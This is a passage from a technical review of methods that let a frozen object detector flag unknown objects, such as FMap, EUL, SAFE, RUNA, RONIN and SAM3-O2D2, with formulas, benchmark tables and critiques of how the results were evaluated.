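Studies of other tasks disagree about the best layer, partly because they score the layers differently. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that most image networks detect OoD images best near their final layer, and that using a single intermediate layer instead brings small and inconsistent gains at best. For classification models, it applies the network's own classification head to every layer, which puts earlier layers at a disadvantage because the head was trained on the final layer. PLUM avoids this by computing separate class means and covariance for each layer.

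*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that several hidden layers of a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10 detected out-of-distribution (OoD) inputs better than its output did. The paper picked the best layer using the OoD test results, so that layer's performance is an upper limit on what choosing a layer could achieve. A user who doesn't know the unknown objects in advance can't count on reaching it.

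Pixel-level results are closer to PLUM's. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared layers of DINOv2, a 24-layer image transformer. Layers 16 and 21 worked best, layers 1, 6 and 12 captured too little about the image's content, and the last layer was less informative than the best two. DINOv2 learned its features without class labels, so its last layer can't be weaker because it specialised in a list of known classes. It might be weaker because it specialised in DINOv2's own training task, as the last layers of any network can.

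### What this suggests for FMap

FMap reads one feature map for each of YOLOv8's three strides. Martinez-Seras and colleagues say that these maps come from the "feature extraction part" of the detector, but neither they nor the README of their code, as reproduced in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, names the exact layer. They attribute the separate strides to the feature pyramid and note that the detector makes predictions at each one. FMap therefore most likely reads the pyramid's output maps, which would put it just past the task boundary.

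If so, backbone features might improve it. In Faster R-CNN on PASCAL-VOC, the ranked distance was 10.7 points better on res5 than on the pyramid. That gain may not carry over, because Martinez-Seras and colleagues trained their YOLOv8 from scratch on PASCAL-VOC for 300 epochs. Every layer, including the backbone, learned only from images labelled with the 20 known classes. If res5 did better because of earlier training on ImageNet, this backbone lacks that advantage.

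A simple test would keep FMap's boxes, distance and clustering but pool the backbone maps at strides 8, 16 and 32 instead of the maps it uses now. A second version could read only the last backbone stage for every box, as PLUM does. Both versions should still compare boxes of similar size, since the gain from res5 on PASCAL-VOC depended heavily on that. The thresholds would need to be set on new images of known objects. Otherwise, a change in how many known boxes FMap rejects could be mistaken for an improvement from the new layer.

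No comparison of this kind appears to have been published for FMap, or for other post-hoc scores on YOLOv8 or RT-DETR. Montoya and colleagues benchmark both detectors, but they compute their nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores from the next-to-last activations, where PLUM's distance did poorly on PASCAL-VOC. Their results may therefore understate how well these two scores could work with backbone features.

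## Finding unknown objects that the detector gave no box

A better layer might help FMap flag more of YOLOv8's boxes, but it can't help with a giraffe that has no box, because a score can only relabel existing boxes. On COCO-Mix, with a confidence threshold of 0.05, this limits recall to about 20%. Checking the boxes with a stronger model doesn't raise that limit. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) compares a detector's output with that of SAM3, a large separate image model, but looks for unknown objects only among the detector's boxes.

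Finding more unknown objects therefore requires more boxes. A user can lower the confidence threshold so that the frozen detector outputs more candidates, or propose boxes another way, for example from the feature maps.

### Lowering the confidence threshold

YOLOv8 computes its 8,400 candidates whatever the threshold is, so lowering the threshold takes little extra computation. Martinez-Seras and colleagues tested FMap, with L1 distance and one cluster, at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.005. On COCO-Mix, the lower threshold raised U-REC from 0.075 to 0.151, but it also raised A-OSE from 368 to 536. Of the roughly 370 unknown objects that gained a matching box, FMap therefore flagged about 202 as unknown and left 168 with a known label.

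Even at 0.005, about 65% of the unknown objects had no matching box. Precision (U-PRE) fell from 0.216 to 0.152 because FMap flagged more boxes on known objects and background.

The fall in mAP on PASCAL-VOC, from 0.662 to 0.629, is harder to explain. Boxes with very low confidence come last in the ranking, so they can add area under the precision-recall curve but shouldn't remove any. If Martinez-Seras and colleagues recomputed FMap's OoD thresholds for each confidence threshold, the new OoD thresholds may have rejected more of the confident boxes.

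### From a feature map to boxes

Martinez-Seras and colleagues propose an alternative, enhanced unknown localization (EUL), which draws boxes without using the detector's confidences. They hypothesize that high-resolution feature maps contain information about unknown objects that never reaches the output. Liang and colleagues provide some support for this. In their Faster R-CNN-based detector, some channels of the deep features responded to unknown objects such as a flag, and they conclude that a pretrained backbone encodes many unknown objects. The YOLOv8 used with EUL may encode fewer, because it learned only from images labelled with the 20 PASCAL-VOC classes.

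EUL starts with the highest-resolution feature map. In YOLOv8 this map has a stride of 8, so an object 20 pixels wide spans 2.5 cells.

The next step reduces the activation vector $v$ of each cell to a single saliency value, using the mean absolute deviation over its $D$ channels:

$$s=\frac1D\sum_{j=1}^{D}|v_j-\bar v|$$

where $\bar v$ is the mean of the entries. With four channels, a cell with activations $(0,3,0,1)$ has a saliency of 1, while one with $(0.1,0.1,0.2,0)$ has a saliency of 0.05. A cell gets a high value when a few channels respond much more strongly than the rest, whatever those channels represent. That can happen on a giraffe, but also on a road marking or a sharp shadow.

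EUL then has to decide which cells are salient enough to belong to an object. It uses Otsu's method, which tries every threshold $t$ and picks the one that best separates the values into two groups:

$$\max_t\ w_0(t)\,w_1(t)\,\big(\mu_1(t)-\mu_0(t)\big)^2$$

Here $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of cells below and above the threshold, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their mean saliencies. Suppose six background cells have a saliency of 1, two cells on a faint object have 4, and two cells on a bright object have 10. A threshold between 4 and 10 gives $0.8\times0.2\times(10-1.75)^2\approx10.9$, and one between 1 and 4 gives $0.6\times0.4\times(7-1)^2\approx8.6$. Otsu's method picks the first, so it assigns the faint object to the background.

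Applying the method again to the eight cells below the threshold separates the faint object too. EUL uses a fast version of this recursive procedure and makes a black-and-white image for each threshold. However, Otsu's method returns a threshold whenever the values differ at all, so it divides even a picture of an empty road into "object" and "background".

EUL groups the salient cells into regions with connected-component labelling. The algorithm gives one salient cell a number and spreads that number to neighbouring salient cells until no connected ones are left. It then starts again from a salient cell without a number. Two objects that touch can merge into one region, and a giraffe whose neck has low saliency can split into a head and a body.

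Finally, EUL draws the smallest box around each region and scales it up to the image. A region 5 cells wide and 10 cells high becomes a box of 40 × 80 pixels. Rounding to whole cells can make the box much too large for a small object. A square object 20 pixels wide touches three or four cells in each direction, depending on where it lies. If all of them are salient, the box is 24 or 32 pixels wide and its IoU with the object is 0.69 or 0.39. The larger box would count as a miss.

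### Ranking the boxes by entropy

These steps produce many boxes, and EUL keeps only the best $k$ in each image. It pools the stride-8 features inside each box and computes the distance $d_c$ to the nearest cluster centre of every known class $c$. It then divides the distances by their sum and computes an entropy:

$$H(b)=-\sum_{c=1}^{K}d_c^{*}\log_K d_c^{*},\qquad d_c^{*}=\frac{d_c}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}d_j}$$

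Boxes with the lowest entropy rank first. An example with three known classes shows how the rule behaves:

| Distances to the three classes | Entropy |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 1 |
| (0.2, 1, 1) | 0.85 |
| (10, 10, 100) | 0.52 |

A region close to one class ranks ahead of a region equally far from all three. Because the distances are divided by their sum, making a region ten times as far from every class doesn't change its entropy. The region in the last row is far from every class, but it ranks first because it is much farther from one class than from the other two.

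Martinez-Seras and colleagues justify the rule by hypothesising that a box with lower entropy is more likely to contain an object. A plot by Liang and colleagues partly supports this, because unknown objects in it tend to lie among several known classes, while regions without an object lie far from those classes. But the plot uses t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional features on a plane and preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances, so it is weak evidence of how far away the background is. Even if the background is farther from all classes, entropy is a poor way to use that fact because it ignores overall distance.

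With the 20 PASCAL-VOC classes, closeness to a single class has little effect on a region's entropy. A region at distance 0.2 from one class and 1 from the other 19 has an entropy of 0.992. A region at distance 0.7 from ten classes and 1.3 from the other ten has a lower entropy, 0.985, so it ranks higher even though it isn't close to any class. This could happen when a region vaguely resembles animals more than vehicles and furniture.

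The rule can also select known objects, since a horse is close to the horse centres and far from most others. Martinez-Seras and colleagues don't describe a step that removes proposals on objects the detector has already found. Another weakness is that the stride-8 centres come from known objects predicted at stride 8, which are mostly small, so if EUL finds a giraffe that fills the frame, it compares the giraffe with small horses and cows.

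Martinez-Seras and colleagues call EUL unsupervised, which is accurate for drawing the boxes, since that step uses no labels beyond those that trained the detector. The ranking does depend on labels, because it uses FMap's class centres. EUL never needs examples of unknown objects.

### What EUL gained

The results for FMap with and without EUL come from the same detector, distance, clusters and confidence threshold. Each cell gives the value without EUL and then with it. U-REC and U-PRE are for COCO-OoD:

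| Distance and clusters | Confidence threshold | U-REC | U-PRE | U-F1, COCO-OoD | U-F1, COCO-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, one | 0.05 | 0.127 → 0.270 | 0.578 → 0.239 | 0.209 → 0.254 | 0.111 → 0.119 |
| L1, one | 0.01 | 0.197 → 0.327 | 0.440 → 0.241 | 0.272 → 0.277 | 0.146 → 0.132 |
| L1, one | 0.005 | 0.238 → 0.358 | 0.381 → 0.233 | 0.293 → 0.282 | 0.152 → 0.134 |
| L2, ten (KMeans) | 0.01 | 0.277 → 0.371 | 0.412 → 0.234 | 0.331 → 0.287 | 0.173 → 0.144 |

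In the first row, EUL more than doubled recall, while mAP on PASCAL-VOC stayed at 0.662 and A-OSE on COCO-Mix stayed at 368. EUL cannot change either of these metrics, because both depend only on boxes with known labels, and EUL does not add or remove any of those. If the detector has labeled a giraffe "horse", an extra "unknown" box around the giraffe does not correct that error.

Recall alone would make EUL look better than it is. *Open-set object detection* (2024) warns that high recall shows only that some "unknown" boxes landed on unknown objects, and says recall should be judged together with precision at several thresholds. The retrained detector ORE is an extreme case. Its U-REC on COCO-OoD is 0.782, but its U-PRE of 0.153 implies about 17 "unknown" boxes per image, though the average image has 3.3 unknown objects. *UN-DETR* (2024) also notes that ORE's high recall comes with many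 boxes on things that aren't objects.

By the same arithmetic, EUL added about 1,500 boxes on COCO-OoD in each of the four rows, or about three per image. Martinez-Seras and colleagues don't state $k$, but the similar counts suggest it is a small fixed number. About 237 of the added boxes (16%) found another unknown object in the first row. Only about 156 (10%) did in the last row, because FMap had already flagged more of the unknown objects.

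These rates explain why U-F1 sometimes rises and sometimes falls. If $N$ is the number of boxes flagged as unknown and $P$ is the number of annotated unknown objects, then

$$\text{U-F1}=\frac{2\,TP_u}{N+P}$$

Adding boxes raises U-F1 only if their success rate is more than half the current U-F1. U-F1 rises in the first row, where 16% is more than half of 0.209, and falls in the last row, where 10% is less than half of 0.331. On COCO-Mix the success rate in the first row is only 6%, probably in part because some of the added boxes are on known objects. Martinez-Seras and colleagues similarly conclude that EUL helps only when a configuration has a high mAP and a low U-F1.

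Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 gives almost the same recall on COCO-Mix as adding EUL at 0.05. This makes the two remedies easy to compare. The counts of boxes and objects are estimates from the published recall and precision:

| FMap with L1 and one cluster | Unknown objects found | False "unknown" boxes | A-OSE | mAP, COCO-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.05 | 199 | 720 | 368 | 0.435 |
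| Threshold 0.005 | 401 | 2,200 | 536 | 0.407 |
| Threshold 0.05 with EUL | 399 | 3,600 | 368 | 0.435 |

EUL produces about 1,400 more false "unknown" boxes than the lower threshold, but 168 fewer unknown objects get a known label with EUL. EUL may therefore be the better choice for a wildlife count. A robot that stops for every unknown object would probably do better with the lower threshold.

It is hard to tell whether the entropy rule contributes to the gain, because it was not compared with a simpler way of choosing boxes. Keeping three of EUL's boxes at random, or the three with the highest saliency, would show whether ranking by entropy finds more objects. A fixed $k$ is also a problem. Liang and colleagues reject it because nobody knows in advance how many objects an image contains. Their retrained detector instead groups its high-scoring proposals and keeps the best box from each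 group.

### Boxes from outside the detector

A user can also keep the detector frozen and take boxes from a class-agnostic method, which looks for objects without classifying them. RoIAlign can then pool the detector's features inside each box, and a score such as FMap or PLUM can compare them with the features of known objects. But the features of a patch of sky are far from those of every known class, so a distance score may flag it as an unknown object. The class-agnostic method therefore has to separate objects from background.

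Selective search is an older method of this kind. It divides an image into small regions, repeatedly merges neighbours that look alike, and draws a box around each region formed along the way. It needs no training, but it also boxes many object parts and patches of background. Martinez-Seras and colleagues report that *Revisiting Open World Object Detection*, an earlier work on retrained detectors, uses selective search to help a region proposal network find unknown objects. They don't compare selective search with EUL.

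Newer systems often use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whatever lies at a given point. *Adapting Frozen Promptable Segmenters to User-Defined Taxonomies via Few-Shot Proposal Learning* (2026) describes the automatic version of its successor, SAM2. This version places a regular grid of points over the image, computes masks for them, and filters the masks by quality and overlap. The smallest box around each remaining mask can serve as a proposal. Unlike EUL's regions, these masks don't depend on what a 20-class detector learned.

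However, SAM's masks can cover parts of objects as well as whole ones. For a single point on a car, SAM may outline the car, a door or the door handle. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) found that the masks cover a broader range of objects than the labels in 3D datasets but include many fragments and parts. To filter these out, it multiplies SAM's own quality estimate for each mask by the score from a separate class-agnostic detector and discards masks with a low product. *E-SAM* (2025) removes overlapping masks, merges parts into whole objects and refines areas that SAM segmented incompletely, all without training.

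*Annotator-Free Object Detection via Foundation Model Collaboration* (2026) also found that using CLIP scores to remove overlapping SAM proposals improved detection. Training a detector on the remaining boxes improved detection further on all four datasets tested, which the paper attributes to more accurate boxes. Inaccurate boxes may also be a weakness of EUL, whose boxes follow the edges of salient cells without any learned correction.

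Some recent models learn to propose boxes directly. Grounding DINO is a detector that finds objects matching a text prompt. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Free Universal Region Proposal Network*, replace its text input with a learned vector that adapts to the image. They measure average recall, which is the share of annotated objects that a fixed number of boxes covers, averaged over several IoU thresholds. Their first test collection, CD-FSOD, includes insects, drawings, aerial and underwater images, and industrial defects. The second, ODinW13, includes wildlife and household objects:

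| Source of boxes | CD-FSOD, 100 boxes | CD-FSOD, 900 boxes | ODinW13, 100 boxes | ODinW13, 900 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard region proposal network | 32.0 | 45.7 | 49.0 | 55.7 |
| Cascade RPN | 45.8 | 56.9 | 60.9 | 70.2 |
| Grounding DINO with the prompt "object" | 54.7 | 61.6 | 69.1 | 72.4 |
| PF-RPN (Tang and colleagues) | 60.7 | 68.2 | 76.5 | 79.8 |

PF-RPN covers far more objects than a standard region proposal network, but it still struggles with small ones. On CD-FSOD, its average recall is 38.5 for small objects and 80.3 for large ones. These recalls were measured with many more boxes per image than EUL's three. If a method outputs 100 boxes for an image with three unknown objects, at least 97 are wrong or redundant, and a later step has to remove them.

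A smaller change is possible if the detector already accepts text prompts. *WeDetect* (2025) freezes such a detector and trains only one general "object" prompt, so that the detector outputs class-agnostic boxes. This doesn't work directly on a YOLOv8 with 20 fixed outputs, because that model has no prompt to replace.

Comparing EUL with any of these methods would require the same number of boxes per image. *ECAD* (2026) uses a fixed number when it compares class-agnostic detectors, so that a method can't raise its recall by proposing more. The comparison would also need test objects that are new to both models. Most of the unknown classes in COCO-OoD and COCO-Mix are MS-COCO classes that the frozen detector doesn't know, but Tang and colleagues trained PF-RPN on 5% of MS-COCO, with all 80 classes, and on images from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Good recall on these datasets would be useful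 for finding zebras and giraffes in practice, but it wouldn't show how well PF-RPN finds objects that neither model has seen in training.

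## Adding a trained module or a second model

A region proposal model gives a frozen detector more boxes. Other additions improve the decision about each box the detector already has. One is a small network trained on the detector's features, which may use evidence that is diluted in a plain distance measure. Another is a second, larger model trained on many more kinds of object.

### How SAFE works

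Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *SAFE*, train a small network on four layers of the backbone. They chose these layers for two properties. The first is sensitivity, which means that different inputs get different features. For two inputs $x$ and $x^*$ and a feature function $f$, a well-behaved network satisfies

$$L_1\lVert x-x^*\rVert\le\lVert f(x)-f(x^*)\rVert\le L_2\lVert x-x^*\rVert$$

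for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The lower bound is sensitivity, and the upper bound prevents small changes in the image from causing huge changes in the features. A pretrained detector comes with no guarantee of either bound. However, earlier research found that residual connections make a network fairly sensitive by themselves. Such a connection adds a block's input $h$ to its output, giving $h+g(h)$. If a horse and a giraffe differ by 4 in one entry of $h$ and $g$ ignores that entry, the sums still differ by 4.

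The second property comes from batch normalisation, which rescales each channel $z$ using a mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ stored during training:

$$\mathrm{BN}(z)=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon_0}}+\beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned and $\epsilon_0$ is a tiny constant. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the training images. An unknown object with an activation of 5 then gets a normalised value of 6, far outside the usual range. Such values can make the class outputs overconfident, but a second network can also use them as a warning.

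ResNet-50 has 16 residual connections, 12 of which copy their input unchanged. The other four, one at the start of each stage, apply a convolution and batch normalisation because the number of channels changes. SAFE uses these four. The sensitivity argument fits the 12 plain connections better, since a convolution can discard differences. The case for using SAFE's four layers therefore depends mainly on experiments.

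For each output box, SAFE uses RoIAlign to pool each of the four feature maps to one number per channel, then joins the results into one vector. The maps have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, so the vector has 3,840 entries.

The small network also needs something to learn as "unknown". SAFE makes surrogate outliers from known objects with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the detector's loss $J$:

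$$x^{o}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xJ(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the detector's weights, $y$ for the labels and $\epsilon$ for the size of the shift. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon$ is 8, a pixel at 120 becomes 112 or 128. ODIN's perturbation has the same form, but ODIN changes the test image, while SAFE changes only training images. Training then has four steps:

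1. Run the frozen detector on a clean training image and keep its boxes.
2. Make the perturbed copy of the image.
3. Pool the four layers inside the same boxes in both images.
4. Train a network with three fully connected layers to tell the clean vectors from the perturbed ones.

This task teaches the network how activations change when the pixels contain a particular kind of noise. Both images show the same horse in the same place, so the network can't learn from them what an unfamiliar animal looks like. SAFE can flag a giraffe only if the giraffe changes the activations in the four layers in a similar way.

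### SAFE's results

Wilson and colleagues tested SAFE on Faster R-CNN with two backbones, ResNet-50 and RegNetX4.0, and averaged five training runs. Lee and colleagues later ran the published ResNet-50 version in their comparison with PLUM. Each cell gives AUROC followed by FPR95:

| ID dataset | OoD images | ResNet-50, original | RegNetX4.0, original | ResNet-50, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | MS-COCO | 80.30 / 47.40 | 87.03 / 36.32 | 78.61 / 51.07 |
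| PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 92.28 / 20.06 | 94.38 / 17.69 | 90.71 / 24.04 |
| BDD100K | MS-COCO | 88.96 / 32.56 | 93.91 / 21.69 | 92.02 / 23.85 |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 94.64 / 16.04 | 95.97 / 13.98 | 95.28 / 13.95 |

The re-run seems to represent SAFE fairly. On PASCAL-VOC, its AUROC is 1.7 and 1.6 points lower than in the original runs, which had standard deviations of 2.4 and 1.0. On BDD100K, its AUROC is higher than the original.

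SAFE does much better with OpenImages than with MS-COCO. On PASCAL-VOC with the ResNet-50 backbone, its original AUROC differs by 12 points between the two, whereas the energy score's AUROC in the same table differs by less than one point (82.98 and 83.69). With MS-COCO, SAFE has a lower AUROC than the energy score but a better FPR95. The gap between the two datasets may arise because SAFE partly recognises which photograph collection an image comes from.

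Wilson and colleagues also trained the small network on other layers of the PASCAL-VOC detector. These are the AUROC values:

| Layers | MS-COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen at random | 68.09 | 75.31 |
| Four chosen at random | 65.19 | 68.82 |
| Sixteen chosen at random | 67.31 | 73.02 |
| The 12 plain residual connections | 81.87 | 91.33 |
| All 60 layers | 81.30 | 89.88 |
| SAFE's four | 80.30 | 92.28 |

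SAFE's layers are clearly better than random ones, but the 12 plain connections do about as well. This supports the argument for residual connections more than the argument for combining them with a convolution and batch normalisation. SAFE's choice still greatly reduces the size of the small network, because its weight matrices grow with the square of the input length.

Single layers of the feature pyramid did poorly. Wilson and colleagues point out that these are the only convolutions in the detector without batch normalisation. Lee and colleagues would expect the same result because the pyramid lies past the task boundary. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

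SAFE works well across a range of perturbation sizes. With ResNet-50, values of $\epsilon$ from 4 to 8 worked well in all pairings, and on BDD100K any value from 1 to 20 gave better results than VOS. These comparisons used the OoD test sets, so the results at the published settings (8 for ResNet-50 and 1 for RegNetX4.0) may be slightly optimistic. SAFE has trouble with unknown objects that resemble a known class. In two examples from Wilson and colleagues, the BDD100K detector labels an airplane as a truck or car, and SAFE does not flag it as unknown.

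### Checking whether a score depends on the object

The known and unknown objects in the VOS benchmark come from different photograph collections, so a score can have a high AUROC without responding to the objects at all. Lee and colleagues tested PLUM and nine other scores for this in two ways.

The first check uses background boxes. For every detected box, Lee and colleagues place another box of the same size at random elsewhere in the photograph, where it doesn't overlap any detection. The AUROC on these boxes should ideally be 50, and a higher or lower value means that the score separates the collections.

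The second check takes the known objects from MS-COCO as well, which should barely change the AUROC. The table lists the departure from 50 for each pairing, followed by the change in AUROC in the second check:

| Score | VOC, MS-COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, MS-COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages | Change with MS-COCO source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2.2 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 5.1 | +2.1 |
| ODIN | 5.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 11.3 | −0.9 |
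| Energy | 5.2 | 0.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | −1.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 4.4 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 26.7 | +3.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 4.2 | −2.0 |
| ViM | 7.3 | 17.6 | 12.7 | 25.2 | +0.1 |
| SAFE | 20.7 | 39.3 | 43.3 | 43.5 | −28.4 |
| VOS | 8.9 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 13.1 | +0.1 |
| SIREN | 1.9 | 9.4 | – | – | +1.5 |
| PLUM | 5.3 | 23.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 | −0.6 |

On BDD100K with OpenImages, SAFE's AUROC on background boxes differs from chance (50) by 43.5 points, which puts it at 93.5 if the difference is upwards. Its AUROC on detected objects is 95.28, so it separates the two datasets almost as well when the box contains no object. In the second check, its AUROC falls by 28.4 points from about 78.6, which leaves it close to chance.

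When Lee and colleagues shifted the boxes at random, SAFE's AUROC changed by at most 0.2 points. Such insensitivity to box placement would normally be a strength, but it would also occur if SAFE's score were based on the style of the whole photograph.

The training task may explain this. The surrogate outliers differ from clean objects in fine pixel noise, and photograph collections also differ in fine texture, for example because of their cameras and compression. SAFE also uses early layers, which tend to respond to such differences. Training the network only on the last stage, or with surrogate outliers that change an object's shape, would test this explanation.

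The background check is imperfect because OoD images contain many unknown objects that the detector missed, and a box that overlaps no detection may contain one. Even a perfect score would then have an AUROC slightly above 50. This can't explain SAFE's result, however, because MSP stays within 6.4 points of 50 in every pairing.

PLUM changed by just 0.6 points in the second check, but that check used only MS-COCO, where PLUM's background result was already good. The check didn't cover the pairing of PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages, where PLUM's result is most doubtful, so it doesn't explain the 23.5-point departure there.

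Lee and colleagues developed PLUM, so they had an interest in the outcome, although they also published PLUM's failure. An independent test could use COCO-Mix, whose images contain both known and unknown objects. A score that responds only to the photograph as a whole would barely separate the two. It would have the same problem on a robot with a single camera, where SAFE might mostly flag changes such as rain or blur.

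### Comparing boxes with class names

*RUNA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. CLIP can compare an image with any written class name, so the score doesn't depend on the detector's features.

For each box, RUNA encodes the cropped object and the whole image, with a slight blur meant to emphasise the object. It averages the two vectors and passes the result through a projection layer to get an image vector $v$. The score is the highest cosine similarity between $v$ and the text vectors $t_c$ of the known classes:

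$$S_{\mathrm{RUNA}}=\max_c\cos(v,t_c)$$

Each text has the form "a photo of a horse". If the detector labels a giraffe "horse", RUNA should find only a weak match with every known name. The detector and most of CLIP stay frozen. Zhang and colleagues train only the projection layer for cropped objects, using ten labelled boxes per class (200 in total for PASCAL-VOC). The training pulls each crop towards its own class name and away from the others. Training on the whole dataset improved results little further.

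They also tested the parts separately on Faster R-CNN. The table gives AUROC:

| Input to CLIP | Projection trained? | VOC, MS-COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, MS-COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | No | 84.65 | 91.19 | 69.10 | 70.94 |
| Whole image | No | 87.49 | 91.45 | 84.19 | 89.21 |
| Both | No | 88.92 | 91.78 | 85.37 | 89.90 |
| Crop | Yes | 90.17 | 92.01 | 92.26 | 93.34 |
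| Both | Yes | 92.48 | 93.63 | 93.92 | 96.76 |

The second row is concerning because, before training, the whole image works much better than the crop on BDD100K. This is probably because a street scene resembles "a photo of a car" whatever is in the box. A score based mainly on the scene would have trouble separating a deer from the cars around it. After training, the crop alone has an AUROC above 92 on BDD100K, so RUNA doesn't depend entirely on the scene. But Lee and colleagues didn't include RUNA in their checks, and a background test is particularly important for RUNA because it uses the whole image.

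PLUM has a higher AUROC than the complete RUNA in three of the four pairings, but RUNA has a lower FPR95 in all four. On the PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO pairing, FPR95 is 30.67 for RUNA and 44.16 for PLUM, so at the same false-alarm rate RUNA flags about 69% of OoD boxes and PLUM about 56%. The numbers come from separate papers, and RUNA's may contain errors. For BDD100K, a table in the RUNA paper lists the same two AUROC values (88.46 and 86.92) for both VOS and a CLIP baseline but different FPR95 values, which looks like a copying mistake.

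The CLIP version in RUNA has about 150 million parameters. Encoding took 84 milliseconds for one cropped image, 220 for five and 410 for ten, not counting the whole-image encoder. Larger versions of CLIP improved the untrained crop score only slightly, and the largest took 4.7 seconds for ten images.

UNI-OOD, a later method that *SAM3-O2D2* describes, also adapts CLIP with a few labelled examples. It encodes the object and its background separately.

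### Repainting the object

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator as the second model. Its method, RONIN, erases the object inside a box and uses a generator such as Stable Diffusion to fill the gap with an object of the predicted class. If the detector has labelled a giraffe "horse", the generator fills the gap with a horse. A real horse should resemble the generated one more closely than a giraffe does.

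RONIN uses CLIP to compare the original object with the generated one, and each of them with the class name, then combines the three similarities into one score. Nguyen and colleagues chose a generator because it learns from a different objective than a detector, so the two should be less likely to make the same mistakes. RONIN requires no training, but it is slow because the generator takes many steps to produce the new object.

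The experiments are small. *SAM3-O2D2*, which takes its baseline results from Nguyen and colleagues, describes test sets of 400 images each from PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO and OpenImages and 200 from BDD100K. In its comparison on Deformable DETR, RONIN was the best of the earlier methods that need no training, with an average rank of 2.0 on PASCAL-VOC and 2.6 on BDD100K. The competing scores were less consistent. The energy score came third on PASCAL-VOC and the Mahalanobis distance did well on BDD100K, but each ranked lower on the other dataset. Most of these baselines were designed for whole images and had to treat each cropped object as a whole image, so beating them is a fairly weak test.

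### Asking a second detector

SAM3-O2D2 replaces RONIN's generator with SAM3, which finds objects that match a text prompt. It uses SAM3 as a second opinion on each label:

1. Collect the distinct classes that the frozen detector predicted in the image.
2. Prompt SAM3 with each class name and collect its boxes and confidences.
3. For each detector box $b$, keep the SAM3 boxes $\bar b_m$ of the same class that overlap it sufficiently.
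4. Accept $b$ as known if at least one of them has a high enough confidence.

If $\bar u_m$ is the confidence of SAM3 box $\bar b_m$, this amounts to the score

$$S(b)=\max\{\bar u_m:\mathrm{IoU}(b,\bar b_m)\ge\theta\}$$

with a value of 0 if no box overlaps enough. In the paper's example, the detector labels an elephant "cow". Prompted with "cow", SAM3 finds nothing at that position, so the system flags the box. A user can also see why the system flagged it, which is harder with a feature distance.

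SAM3-O2D2 requires no training. It ranked first in both AUROC and FPR95 in all four pairings, on the same small test sets as RONIN. It was compared with two trained methods, VOS and SIREN, and with methods that need no training, but not with SAFE or PLUM. The results don't show whether SAM3 improves on PLUM enough to justify the extra computation.

The overlap threshold $\theta$ had little effect on the results, and the lowest value tested, 0.1, worked best. The paper warns against relying on that value because the benchmark assumes that known and unknown objects never share an image. If a horse and a zebra stand side by side, SAM3's box on the horse could overlap the zebra's box by more than 10% and wrongly confirm the label "horse" for the zebra.

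SAM3 encodes the image once and runs its detection part once for each distinct predicted class, regardless of the number of boxes. For example, seven objects from three classes need three detection runs. The text vectors can be computed in advance.

The three methods also treat mislabelled known objects differently. If the detector labels a cow "horse", RONIN and SAM3-O2D2 tend to flag it because they test the predicted label, while RUNA tends to accept it because the crop matches "cow", another known class. FMap and PLUM differ in the same way.

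### Whether the second model has seen the unknown objects

A second model may recognize an object well even though the frozen detector has no class for it. CLIP and Stable Diffusion were trained on huge collections of captioned web images, which almost certainly include zebras and giraffes. SAM3 can also recognize a wide range of everyday objects, which *SAM3-O2D2* presents as an advantage.

A second model that already recognises zebras is useful for stopping a detector from calling them horses. But the benchmark then measures how well the second model recognises familiar things, so the results may not carry over to objects new to both models, such as a newly designed machine. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this limitation.

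The second model can reject an unknown object's label without recognising the object. SAM3 only has to determine that an elephant isn't a cow, and RUNA only compares the object with known class names. Having seen elephants in training probably still helps, because a model that has learned to tell elephants from cows is less likely to match an elephant with "cow". Testing the models on kinds of objects that first appeared after their training data was collected could measure how much of the performance depends on such earlier exposure.

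PLUM may benefit from earlier exposure too, through a backbone first trained on ImageNet, but CLIP has learned from far more varied images.

### What each option needs

All of these methods need some known objects for setting the OoD threshold. Their other requirements differ considerably:

| Method | What is trained | Data for preparation | Extra work for each image | Main extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
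| PLUM | Nothing | ID images, no labels | Pooling and distances | 4.2 million numbers |
| SAFE | Three-layer network | Labelled ID images and perturbed copies | Pooling and a small network | Roughly 9 million weights |
| RUNA | One CLIP projection layer | Ten labelled boxes per class | CLIP on the whole image and every crop | About 150 million parameters |
| RONIN | Nothing | Class names | Image generation and CLIP comparisons | An image generator and CLIP |
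| SAM3-O2D2 | Nothing | Class names | SAM3 encoder once, detection part once per predicted class | SAM3 |

The estimate for SAFE assumes that its first layer halves the 3,840 inputs. Preparing SAFE also takes extra computation, because each perturbed copy requires a gradient and another run of the detector. Once trained, SAFE adds little to the detector's running time.

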